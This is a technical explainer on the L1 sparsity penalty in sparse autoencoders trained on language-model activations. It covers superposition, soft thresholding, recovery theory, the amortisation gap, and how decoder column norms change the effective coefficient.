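# The L1 sparsity penalty in sparse autoencoders and how to tune its coefficient

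## What a sparse autoencoder is and where the penalty enters

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activations of a larger one, most often a language model. It takes an activation vector, the list of numbers that the language model produces at one layer for one token (a word or piece of a word), and approximates it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned set. People can often say what one of these directions represents, which they can seldom do for a single neuron. To keep the sums short, the original design adds an L1 penalty to the training loss that grows with the strengths of the directions in use. The person training the autoencoder chooses a coefficient, λ, that sets how much this penalty counts relative to the reconstruction error.

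### Why single neurons are hard to read

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activation vector. A few neurons roughly track one concept, but others, called polysemantic, respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Knowing that a polysemantic neuron is active gives little information about what the model is processing.

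The usual explanation is superposition. Suppose a model represents things as features, meaning directions in its activation space, and has use for more features than the layer has dimensions. Then, as *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out, the features can't each have their own neuron, by the pigeonhole principle. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

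Features that share space interfere with one another, but the interference is tolerable when the features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. The first feature adds 1 to the number and the second subtracts 1. A ReLU, the function that passes positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, reads the first feature from that number and the second from its negative. The reading fails only when both features are present and cancel out. If each is independently present on 1% of inputs, that happens on one input in ten thousand. A purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. Large layers also have room for many features that interfere only slightly, because although only *n* directions can be mutually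 perpendicular in *n* dimensions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues note that rotating two perpendicular features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though there are as many neurons as features. Bricken and colleagues ruled out superposition by training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons stayed polysemantic, because a neuron that fires ambiguously for two features can give better next-token predictions than one that fires for only one of them. Bricken's team abandoned this way of building interpretable models and turned to decomposing existing ones.

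Standard tools for decomposing activation vectors, such as principal component analysis, return at most as many directions as there are dimensions. Undoing superposition requires an "overcomplete" set, with more directions than dimensions, so infinitely many different sums can give the same activation vector. If features are rarely active, the right sum should have few terms, so the natural rule is to look for sparse sums.

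### From activation vector to code and back

The autoencoder has two halves. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, they are

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d\,z + b_d .$$

The encoder, on the left, turns the activation vector $x$ into a longer list $z$, the code. Each entry of the code is the strength of one latent, a hidden unit of the autoencoder. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each strength by that latent's direction, a column of $W_d$, and adds the results to give the copy $\hat{x}$. The terms $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets.

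A latent may or may not match a feature of the language model, so each one has to be checked individually. One of the better-documented latents in *Towards Monosemanticity* responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active, and 98% of those on which its activation exceeds 5.

Some methods find sparse codes better than an encoder made of one matrix and a ReLU. Bricken and colleagues deliberately chose this weaker encoder because it scales to billions of activation vectors and resembles the language model's own layers. A stronger method might find structure that the language model cannot use.

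Training adjusts the weights and offsets to minimise, on average over the data,

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 norm of the code multiplied by the penalty coefficient. Since the ReLU leaves no negative strengths, the L1 norm is the sum of the code's entries. The ReLU already produces some zeros, but *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) observes that it leaves small positive values unchanged, and a code full of them is still dense.

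In a toy example, the activation vectors have two entries and the autoencoder has four latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). These are the same opposed pairs that appeared in the experiment with five features. The encoder uses those directions as its weights, with an offset of −0.5 for each latent, and the decoder has no offset. The input is (3, 1).

Multiplying by the encoder weights gives (3, 1, −3, −1). Adding the offsets gives (2.5, 0.5, −3.5, −1.5), and the ReLU turns this into the code (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0). The decoder returns the copy (2.5, 0.5). Each entry is off by 0.5, so the reconstruction error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The L1 norm of the code is 3, so with λ = 1 the loss is 0.5 + 3 = 3.5.

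Other codes copy this input better, and two of them copy it perfectly:

| Code | Copy | Reconstruction error | Active latents | L1 norm | Loss at λ = 1 | Loss at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | (3, 1) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0) | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| (2, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

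The first two rows have the same reconstruction error, although the first uses four latents where two would be enough. Any positive λ makes their losses differ. At λ = 1, the third row has the lowest loss of the four because its smaller penalty outweighs the small error in its reconstruction. At λ = 2, the fourth row has the lowest loss, and the weaker of the two active latents has gone to zero.

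All this assumes that every latent's direction has length one. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) impose this constraint because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by lengthening the directions and shrinking the activations.

The same paper has direct evidence that the penalty helps. The researchers tested a model on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They edited the model's activations along learned directions to make it give a different name. Directions from a sparse autoencoder brought the output to a given distance from the target with fewer edits than principal components did. Directions from an autoencoder with the coefficient set to zero had no such advantage. A larger coefficient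 made the autoencoder's copies of the activations less accurate, so even a full set of edits left the output further from the target.

### The basic measures

L0 is the average number of nonzero latents per input. In the toy case it is 2. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives an L0 close to 100 for the standard autoencoders in Gemma Scope, Google's open collection for its Gemma 2 models.

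Sparsity usually means L0, the number of active latents, but the L1 penalty measures the sum of their strengths. The codes (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) incur the same penalty because both have an L1 norm of 4, yet the first uses one latent and the second uses four. The code (6, 0, 0, 0) incurs a larger penalty than (1, 1, 1, 1) even though it uses fewer latents. Halving every strength in a code halves the penalty but leaves L0 unchanged. Training minimises the sum rather than the count because a count has no useful gradient. Since λ does not fix L0, L0 has to be measured after training.

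Reconstruction error is the squared distance between an activation vector and its copy. Some papers sum the squared differences over the entries of the vector and others average them. In the toy case the sum is 0.5 and the mean is 0.25, so the same λ gives the penalty more weight relative to the error when the mean is used. Both versions depend on the scale of the activations. Many papers therefore report explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the average squared error to the total variance of the activations. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports an explained variance of 0.9978 on held-out images and says it prefers this measure because raw error depends on scale.

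A copy can be close in distance and still lose something that the language model needs. Loss recovered tests for that. The evaluator runs the language model three times: normally, with the layer's activations replaced by the autoencoder's copies, and with them replaced by zeros. Then

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{loss with copies}}{\text{loss with zeros} - \text{normal loss}} .$$

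If the normal prediction loss is 3.0, replacing the layer's activations with zeros raises it to 4.0, and replacing them with the autoencoder's copies raises it to 3.2, then the autoencoder recovers 80% of the loss added by the zeros. The main autoencoder in *Towards Monosemanticity*, with 4,096 latents, recovered 79%, and one with 131,072 latents and a low coefficient recovered 94.5%. These percentages make the autoencoder look better than it is, because deleting a whole layer does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison. Bricken and colleagues also treat the figure as an overestimate.

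A dead latent is one that no longer fires on any input over a long stretch of data. A ReLU that outputs zero passes no gradient back, so a latent that never fires gets no training signal that could make it fire again. Shi and colleagues report that only about 12 million of the 34 million latents in an autoencoder for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet were alive. The count depends on how long a latent must go without firing to be considered dead. Bricken and colleagues set the threshold at 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activation vectors. They also found a cluster of latents that fired on roughly one token in ten million. Almost none of those were interpretable, so an autoencoder with few dead latents can still have many that are not useful.

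None of these metrics shows that the latents mean anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) trained autoencoders on language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, and got quality metrics broadly similar to those for trained models. The metrics are more useful for checking whether the autoencoder's training worked.

### How the L1 version became the standard

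Sparse autoencoders predate their use on language models. *Position* (2025), which argues for them as tools of discovery, traces the version with an L1 penalty to Coates and Ng's 2011 work on images.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed sparse autoencoders as a remedy for superposition in 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They made synthetic activation vectors from twice as many known features as dimensions, and trained a one-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty to reconstruct them. When λ lay within a range spanning almost a factor of ten, the decoder's directions matched the true features, to the researchers' "slight surprise", although the loss did not reward finding them. Results on a small six-layer language model differed enough from the synthetic ones that the team could not say whether the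 method had worked there.

In the autumn of 2023, two groups argued that sparse autoencoders find interpretable latents in language models. Cunningham and colleagues studied Pythia models with 70 and 410 million parameters. They had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description where the latent would fire, and they scored the latent by how accurate the predictions were. On average the latents scored well above neurons, random directions and principal components, though the advantage faded with depth and was minimal in the last layer. A month later Bricken and colleagues published a much more detailed study of a one-layer model with 512 neurons, training their autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors. Both groups used a ReLU and an L1 penalty, which became the default combination.

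The L1 penalty is no longer the leading way to control sparsity. From 2024 on, researchers introduced designs that do so without penalising activation strength. TopK and BatchTopK keep only the strongest latents, while JumpReLU zeroes everything below a learned threshold. Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) describe BatchTopK and JumpReLU as the state of the art and train the "standard" L1 autoencoder for comparison. *D-Scope* (2026), a study of an image-generating network, also uses an L1 autoencoder for comparison. At an early layer, on unprocessed activations, it explained 99.2% of the variance with an L0 of about 93, while TopK explained 99.97% with an L0 of 64.

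The older L1 design still outperforms newer ones in some tests. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strengths of their synthetic features vary widely, the L1 autoencoder matched the true directions better than any other type. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared autoencoders trained from different random starting points. With an L1 penalty, 95 to 100% of the fifty most important latents reappeared from one run to the next in every model tested. With TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the most important latents were less reproducible than the rest in models where a single direction dominates the activations.

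It is also still common among people who train their own small autoencoders. The aircraft study used a ReLU and an L1 penalty for its 8,192 latents. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) also used both, and trained a separate autoencoder for each attention head it examined.

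## Why an L1 penalty produces sparse features

Ideally, training would minimise L0, the number of active latents. If the decoder's directions were fixed, the best code for an activation vector would be the one that reproduces it with the fewest latents. Finding that code exactly means trying combinations of latents, and an autoencoder with 4,096 latents has about 10⁵⁴ different sets of 20. The problem is NP-hard, so nobody expects a method that solves every case quickly. Gribonval and Schnass (2009) add in *Dictionary Identification* that the exact count is a poor target because it is unstable under noise. A tiny disturbance can turn a sum of three directions into a vector that needs as many directions as the layer has dimensions.

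Gradient descent can't directly minimize the number of active latents. Lowering a latent's activation from 0.5 to 0.4 doesn't change the count, which jumps only at zero. The gradient is therefore zero everywhere else and can't be used to determine which activations to reduce.

Unlike the count, the L1 norm has a useful slope, since lowering any positive strength by 0.1 lowers the norm by 0.1. The norm is also convex, so a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. With the directions fixed, this makes the whole loss convex in the code, and descent cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the best one. For strengths between 0 and 1, the L1 norm is the largest convex function that never exceeds the count. Mathematicians therefore call it the count's convex relaxation, and *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) introduces the L1 autoencoder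 in these terms.

### Why the smallest sum tends to contain zeros

Suppose the activation vectors have two entries and the autoencoder has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation vector (3, 4) has infinitely many exact codes, among them these:

| Code | Active latents | L1 norm | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 25 |
| (1.5, 2, 2.5) | 3 | 6 | 12.5 |
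| (0, 0, 5) | 1 | 5 | 25 |

Of all the exact codes, (0, 0, 5) has the smallest L1 norm and is also the sparsest. The code with the smallest sum of squares is (1.5, 2, 2.5), which uses every latent.

Geometry explains why the L1 penalty favors a sparse code here and a squared penalty does not. In the three-dimensional space of codes, the exact codes for (3, 4) form a straight line. The codes with a given L1 norm form an octahedron whose corners lie on the axes. As the octahedron grows from the origin, it first touches the line at the corner (0, 0, 5), where two of the three latents are zero. The codes with a given sum of squares form a sphere, which has no corners. As the sphere grows, it first touches the line at (1.5, 2, 2.5), where all three latents are nonzero. With thousands of latents, the L1 shape has a huge number of corners and edges, and some latents are zero at every one of them.

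### The threshold for a single latent

Sparse autoencoders trade accuracy against the penalty instead of insisting on an exact copy, and this case is easiest to follow with one latent. Let its direction have length one, let *a* be the component of the activation vector along that direction, and let *f* be the latent's strength. Whatever lies off the direction adds a constant to the reconstruction error. The part of the loss that depends on *f* is

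$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad f \ge 0 .$$

Its derivative is −2(*a* − *f*) + λ, which is zero at *f* = *a* − λ/2. If *a* is smaller than λ/2, that value is negative and so off limits. The loss then rises all the way from *f* = 0, which makes zero the best choice. Together,

$$f = \max\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right).$$

This operation, known as soft thresholding, sets every component below λ/2 to zero and subtracts λ/2 from the rest, which biases the activations of active latents downward. In papers that multiply the squared error by ½ or write the penalty coefficient as 2λ, the threshold is λ instead.

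An L2 penalty replaces λ*f* with λ*f*². The derivative becomes −2(*a* − *f*) + 2λ*f*, and the best strength is *a*/(1 + λ), which is positive whenever *a* is positive, however large λ is. Raising *f* slightly from zero reduces the reconstruction error at a rate of 2*a*. The slope of the L2 penalty, 2λ*f*, is zero at *f* = 0, so a small enough increase always lowers the total loss. The L1 penalty has a slope of λ from the start, so the latent comes on only if 2*a* exceeds λ.

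A penalty on the count itself would charge λ once for being on and nothing for strength. It would keep the latent at its full value when *a*² exceeds λ and drop it otherwise. With λ = 1 the three penalties give these strengths:

| Component *a* | Count penalty | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

### How the encoder applies the threshold

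The formula max(0, *a* − λ/2) is a ReLU with an offset of −λ/2. *Deeply-Sparse Signal rePresentations (DS^2P)* (2018) uses this one-dimensional case to argue that the ReLU "arises in the solution" to a regression with an L1 penalty. If several latents have directions at right angles, the reconstruction error splits into a separate term for each latent, so the formula applies to each one separately. The best code then comes from an encoder that uses the decoder's directions as its weights and −λ/2 as every offset.

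The toy autoencoder in the previous section had offsets of −0.5, the right value for λ = 1. At λ = 2 the threshold rises to 1, which equals the second latent's component for the input (3, 1), so the latent's activation becomes zero.

Papyan, Romano and Elad (2016), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Analyzed via Convolutional Sparse Coding*, used the same identity to interpret each layer of an image-recognition network as a rough search for a sparse code. *A Sparse Coding Interpretation of Neural Networks and Theoretical Implications* (2021) points out that this interpretation fails for positive offsets, which would correspond to a negative λ and so reward activity.

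A trained encoder's offsets need not equal −λ/2, because training adjusts the weights and offsets together, but the penalty does push the offsets down. Raising a latent's offset slightly raises its strength on every input where it fires, so the penalty's gradient on the offset is λ times the share of inputs on which the latent is active. Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) proved in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?* that a latent's average value before the ReLU falls at a training step if the penalty pushes the offset down harder than the reconstruction error can push it up. Their proof assumes centred, uncorrelated data and Gaussian reconstruction errors, which language-model activations won't satisfy exactly.

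The same analysis shows why the encoder needs an offset. Without one, a latent's average value before the ReLU is zero on centred data, whatever its weights, which limits how rarely it can fire. The ReLU also matters because it gives exact zeros, while smooth alternatives such as the sigmoid or softplus only approach zero as their input falls.

### The lasso and sparse coding

Robert Tibshirani introduced the lasso in 1996. It is linear regression with an L1 penalty on the coefficients. Ridge regression penalises the squares of the coefficients and leaves nearly all of them nonzero, whereas the lasso sets some to exactly zero and so selects variables as it fits the model. Finding a code for an activation vector with an L1 penalty is the same problem, with the decoder's directions as the explanatory variables and the activation vector as the outcome. In both problems, the penalty also biases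 the coefficients towards small values. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, trace the first description of this bias to Tibshirani's paper.

In a lasso regression, the explanatory variables are given. Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on the harder problem of learning the directions too, in studies of natural images published in 1996 and 1997. The directions they learned resembled the receptive fields of simple cells in the visual cortex, which are the patterns of light and dark those cells respond to. Arpit and colleagues write the 1997 objective as a squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of the code, which is the sparse autoencoder's loss.

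An autoencoder's encoder computes the code of each input in one pass. In Olshausen and Field's approach, called sparse coding, the code is instead a set of free numbers to be solved for. A typical algorithm alternates between solving for the codes with the directions fixed and improving the directions with the codes fixed. Each step is a convex problem.

As late as 2012, few sparse autoencoders used an L1 penalty, despite its obvious link to sparse coding. A popular alternative was to penalise hidden units whose average activity differed from a low target.

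### When the smallest L1 norm gives the right code

A code can be sparse and still have its zeros in the wrong places. Mathematicians have worked out when minimising the L1 norm recovers the code that actually generated the data. The simplest result, which Papyan and colleagues summarise, concerns directions that are already known. It depends on their coherence μ, the largest absolute dot product between any two different directions of length one. If the true code has fewer than

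$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right)$$

active latents, then no other exact code is as sparse, and the true code is also the one with the smallest L1 norm.

In the example with three latents, the coherence is 0.8 and the limit is 1.125, so the guarantee covers inputs made from a single direction, such as (3, 4). Recovery can fail with two active directions. For example, adding (1, 0) and (0, 1) gives the input (1, 1), whose true code (1, 1, 0) has an L1 norm of 2. The code (0.25, 0, 1.25) also uses two latents, one of them wrong, and gives the same input with a norm of 1.5.

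This guarantee is too weak for language models. O'Neill and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,896 latents on the 768-dimensional activations of GPT-2 Small. Any set of 16,896 directions in 768 dimensions includes a pair with a coherence of at least 0.035, so the guarantee covers at most 14 active latents. But this autoencoder had an average L0 of about 36, meaning that about 36 latents were active on a typical input.

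Compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, gives less restrictive guarantees. They require the directions to satisfy the restricted isometry property, which roughly means that the length of any sparse code barely changes when the decoder turns it into an activation vector. Random directions usually have this property. If *K* of *N* latents are active, the number of dimensions needed for recovery is then proportional to *K* log(*N*/*K*). For 36 active latents out of 16,896, that expression is about 220, well below 768, though the theory does not specify the constant factor. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls the conditions for L1 recovery "surprisingly general". They are harder to rely on in a trained autoencoder, where related latents can have similar directions.

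All of this assumes known directions. Gribonval and Schnass proved one of the first results for directions that have to be learned. They considered data made from as many directions as there are dimensions. Each direction is present in a sample with probability *p*, independently of the others, and its strength follows a Gaussian distribution. A direction's overlap with the others is the square root of the sum of its squared dot products with them. If this overlap is below roughly 1 − *p* for every direction, and there are enough samples, then with high probability the true directions are a local minimum of the L1 criterion. This means no small change to the directions allows exact codes with a lower total L1 norm. The theorem allows more overlap when the data is sparser, and the number of samples required grows only slightly faster than the number of directions.

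Knowing that the true directions are a local minimum helps only if training starts close enough to them. In simulations with two directions, Gribonval and Schnass found that the true pair was typically the only local minimum, but they had no proof for larger cases. Their theorem also doesn't cover noise or overcomplete sets, which have more directions than dimensions and are the kind that sparse autoencoders learn. *On the Local Correctness of L^1 Minimization for Dictionary Learning* (2011) extended the result to overcomplete sets, but still only for local minima.

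### What changes when the directions are learned

The problem is no longer convex when the directions are learned together with the codes. Swapping two latents, along with their directions and strengths, gives a solution with the same loss. Halfway between these two solutions, both latents have the same direction, an average of the original two, and the loss is usually higher. If the problem were convex, the loss at the halfway point could not be higher than at the two solutions.

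Training can get stuck at a poor solution. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) gives an example with two features and two latents, where only the strongest latent may fire. One latent fires equally for both features and reproduces their average, while the other is dead. All the gradients are zero, so training that reaches this state stays there, even though a perfect solution exists. The paper also constructs solutions with zero reconstruction error whose directions match none of the true features.

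Those theorems concern only the reconstruction error. Adding an L1 penalty gives different total losses to many solutions with the same reconstruction error, but the solution with the lowest total loss need not be the true one. Suppose that (1, 0) and (0, 1) are the real features and that both are active in the input (3, 4). Representing the input with those two features takes activations of 3 and 4, which have an L1 norm of 7. An autoencoder with an extra latent could give it the direction (0.6, 0.8) and represent the same input with a single activation of 5, reducing the L1 norm to 5.

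*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, with enough latents, the L1 loss has a global minimum in which each activation vector has its own latent, except that vectors on the same ray can share one. This solution is as sparse as possible but doesn't identify the parts that inputs share. Adding enough latents can also make the problem convex, but for a million activation vectors this would take about 500 billion latents. An L1 autoencoder finds shared parts only because it has too few latents to memorise every combination.

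For autoencoders of realistic size, Dorrell derived a condition that every optimum of the L1 loss must satisfy, relating the angles between latents' directions to how the latents fire together. A standard autoencoder trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small satisfied the pairwise version of this condition for all 14 million pairs among 3,700 sufficiently active latents. The same autoencoder violated it on French and German text, on code, and on other layers, so the test can detect failures. Passing is good evidence that ordinary training gets some way towards the solutions the theory describes, but it doesn't prove that the autoencoder is at an optimum, because the condition is necessary but not sufficient.

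### What a one-pass encoder misses

Dorrell's analysis assumes that each code is the best possible one for its input. When directions overlap, that code depends on all the active latents at once. For directions $d_i$ of length one, it satisfies

$$z_i = \max\Big(0,\; d_i \cdot (x - b_d) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2} - \sum_{j \ne i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j\Big) .$$

The final sum subtracts whatever the other active latents already account for. For the input (3, 4) with λ = 1 and no decoder offset, thresholding without this sum gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). All three latents are active, and the reconstruction is (5.2, 7.1), which is far too large. With the sum, the solution is (0, 0, 4.5), because subtracting the third latent's contribution puts the other two below the threshold. Iterative algorithms find this solution by updating the latents' strengths until they settle.

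A standard encoder has no connections between its latents and makes a single pass. Dorrell notes that this is enough if the directions are all at right angles, which allows at most as many latents as dimensions. It can also be enough if no two directions have a positive dot product, which allows at most twice as many latents as dimensions. The toy autoencoder with four latents in two dimensions was at that limit.

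Giving the encoder its own weights does not make it as accurate as an L1 search over the same directions. In the example with three latents, the third latent should stay off when the input is (1, 0) or (0, 1) at any strength. This requires both of its encoder weights and its offset to be zero or negative, but then it can never fire for (0.6, 0.8), the direction it is supposed to detect. The L1 search gets all these inputs right as long as λ is small compared with their strength.

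The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's code and the best sparse code. It gets its name because the encoder uses one learned mapping for all inputs instead of solving for each input's code separately. O'Neill and colleagues proved that some gap is unavoidable. Suppose *N* sources are compressed into *M* < *N* dimensions, any two of them can be active together, and the encoder gets every case right. Adding a second source must leave the first latent's value unchanged, so the second source contributes nothing to that latent. Because this holds for every pair, the map from sources to latents, before the ReLU, would need *N* independent outputs, but a signal that has passed through *M* dimensions can provide at most *M*.

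The theorem is about perfect recovery of every possible code, so a one-pass encoder can still do well on typical inputs. O'Neill's team cites earlier proofs of this for random codes and encoders that start close to the true directions. The gap between such an encoder and sparse coding therefore has to be measured by experiment. In the team's synthetic data, with 16 sources in 8 dimensions and 3 active at a time, sparse coding recovered the codes over 10% better than an autoencoder did, measured by correlation with the true codes. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) adds that the gap is largest when features are correlated or form hierarchies, as features in real networks probably do.

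Language models show a gap too. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested a compressed design in which each direction has only a few nonzero entries. The researchers kept the trained directions but replaced the encoder with a search that adds latents one at a time, choosing whichever best matches what is still unexplained. At the strongest compression, with seven nonzero entries per direction, the search increased loss recovered by 0.073 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 0.118 on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

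Better codes don't always give more interpretable latents. On GPT-2 Small, O'Neill and colleagues compared the standard encoder with one that had an extra hidden layer, and with an iterative sparse-coding algorithm. GPT-4o, another language model, described 500 latents from each method, and a second copy used the descriptions to predict where the latents would fire. The median scores for these predictions were around 0.6 out of 1 for both the standard encoder and the iterative algorithm, and 0.83 for the encoder with the extra layer. The team had not tuned the iterative algorithm for this scale, so its score is weak evidence of how well sparse coding can do. The higher score for the extra layer weakens one reason Bricken and colleagues gave for using a simple encoder, that a stronger one might find structure the language model can't use. It doesn't refute that reason, because a latent can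 be easy to describe without playing any part in the model's computation.

### Why people use it anyway

The L1 penalty largely lacks a theoretical justification in sparse autoencoders, as its critics argue. The classic recovery theorems assume that the feature directions are known or that the starting point is near the answer, and that the codes solve the L1 problem exactly. Proofs about autoencoders tend to need further assumptions, such as extreme sparsity or no positive dot products between feature directions. None of these results guarantees that an autoencoder with thousands of latents, trained from a random start on a language model's activations, will find the model's features.

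The L1 penalty is practical because it has a gradient wherever a latent is active, adds only a sum to the loss, and needs no search for each input. The iterative algorithm in the GPT-2 comparison took 100 inference steps for every batch of activation vectors, while an encoder takes one pass. That difference matters when an autoencoder trains on billions of activation vectors.

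## Writing the loss so that the coefficient has a fixed meaning

The threshold of λ/2 derived earlier depends on how the loss is written. It assumes that every latent's direction has length one, that the squared error is a sum over the entries of the activation vector, and that λ was chosen for activation vectors of the same size. Training code often breaks at least one of these assumptions, which makes the same λ a stronger or weaker penalty, so a coefficient of 5 in one paper and 0.001 in another can penalize the latents similarly.

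### Decoder scale

The toy autoencoder's code for the input (3, 1) was (2.5, 0.5, 0, 0), with an L1 norm of 3. Halving all the encoder's weights and offsets changes the code to (1.25, 0.25, 0, 0). Doubling the length of every decoder direction then restores the copy to (2.5, 0.5). The reconstruction error and the number of active latents don't change, but the L1 norm is now 1.5. Repeating these two steps brings the penalty arbitrarily close to zero. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) constrain the length of the decoder's columns for this reason, as Cunningham and colleagues did.

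If a latent's decoder column has length *r* and its activation is *z*, the latent adds a vector of length *a* = *rz* to the reconstruction. Its penalty is λ*z* = (λ/*r*)*a*, so it behaves like a latent with a unit-length column and a coefficient of λ/*r*. If training stretches a column to length 10, a nominal λ of 1 acts like 0.1. Columns can also grow by different amounts, which gives different latents different effective coefficients.

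*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows that the loophole exists for any smooth penalty that is lowest at zero, and that adding layers to the decoder generally doesn't close it. TopK autoencoders don't have the loophole, because they keep the *k* strongest latents without penalising their strength. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) therefore treats column normalisation as necessary with an L1 penalty and optional with TopK, although normalisation slightly improved TopK's reconstruction error.

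**Unit-norm columns.** The older remedy is to fix the length of every decoder column at one. Classical sparse coding already had a version of this, which *Improved Training of Sparse Coding Variational Autoencoder via Weight Normalization* (2021) writes as a constraint that each column's length be at most one. An upper limit is enough because a longer column lets its latent's activation shrink, which lowers the penalty, so training pushes the column of any latent in use up to the limit.

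In practice, the training code divides each column by its length after every step. Bricken and colleagues found a flaw in doing only this. Part of the gradient points along the column and would change its length, but the division cancels that change. The Adam optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients, then bases its steps partly on changes that never took effect. Their solution was to remove that part of the gradient *g* before the optimiser uses it:

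$$g \leftarrow g - (g \cdot d)\,d ,$$

where *d* is the column. This gave a "small but real reduction" in the total loss. The division is still needed afterwards, because even a step at right angles to a column makes it slightly longer. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used both operations.

*Training SAEs* (Stevens) gives short PyTorch code for both. The text defines the decoder with one direction per column, but the code computes lengths as if there were one direction per row. Anyone copying the code should check that each latent's direction has length one after a training step.

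Constraining the decoder columns to unit norm also changes the effect of other penalties. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder. With unit-norm columns, the decoder's part of that penalty is constant, so only the encoder's part affects training. The same weight-penalty coefficient can therefore behave differently with and without the constraint.

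**Weighting by column norm.** Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) removes the constraint and changes the penalty instead:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i\,\|d_i\|_2 ,$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder column of latent *i*. Each term in the sum is now the length of the vector that the latent adds to the copy. Halving the strength and doubling the column leaves it unchanged, so the loophole is gone. The team believed this was its most important improvement to training since *Towards Monosemanticity*, but it had not tested every change separately.

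Anthropic suggests 0.1 as a reasonable starting length for the columns in most cases. With the weighted penalty, this choice affects training but not the meaning of λ. With the plain penalty and no constraint, columns of length 0.1 would start with an effective coefficient of 10λ.

After training, an autoencoder with free columns can be converted into one with unit-norm columns that gives identical copies. For each latent whose column has length *r*:

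1. Multiply its row of encoder weights by *r*.
2. Multiply its encoder offset by *r*.
3. Divide its decoder column by *r*.

The conversion leaves the decoder's offset unchanged. Suppose a latent has the column (1.2, 1.6), of length 2, and a strength of 1.5 on some input. After conversion, the column is (0.6, 0.8) and the strength is 3. The latent adds (1.8, 2.4) to the copy in both cases. The weighted penalty before conversion is λ × 1.5 × 2 = 3λ, and the plain penalty afterwards is also 3λ, so λ needs no adjustment when switching between the two remedies. Two training runs with the same λ may still give different results, because the optimiser takes a different path when it can change the columns' lengths.

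The conversion leaves L0 unchanged but changes the sum of the raw strengths, here from 1.5 to 3. Published L1 norms are therefore comparable only if the columns have the same length or the sum includes their lengths. Column length also matters in experiments that edit latents. Adding 1 to a latent's strength moves the activation vector by the length of its column, so equal changes in two autoencoders need not be equal interventions, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies sparse autoencoders to networks that solve physics equations, fixes the columns at length one partly for this reason.

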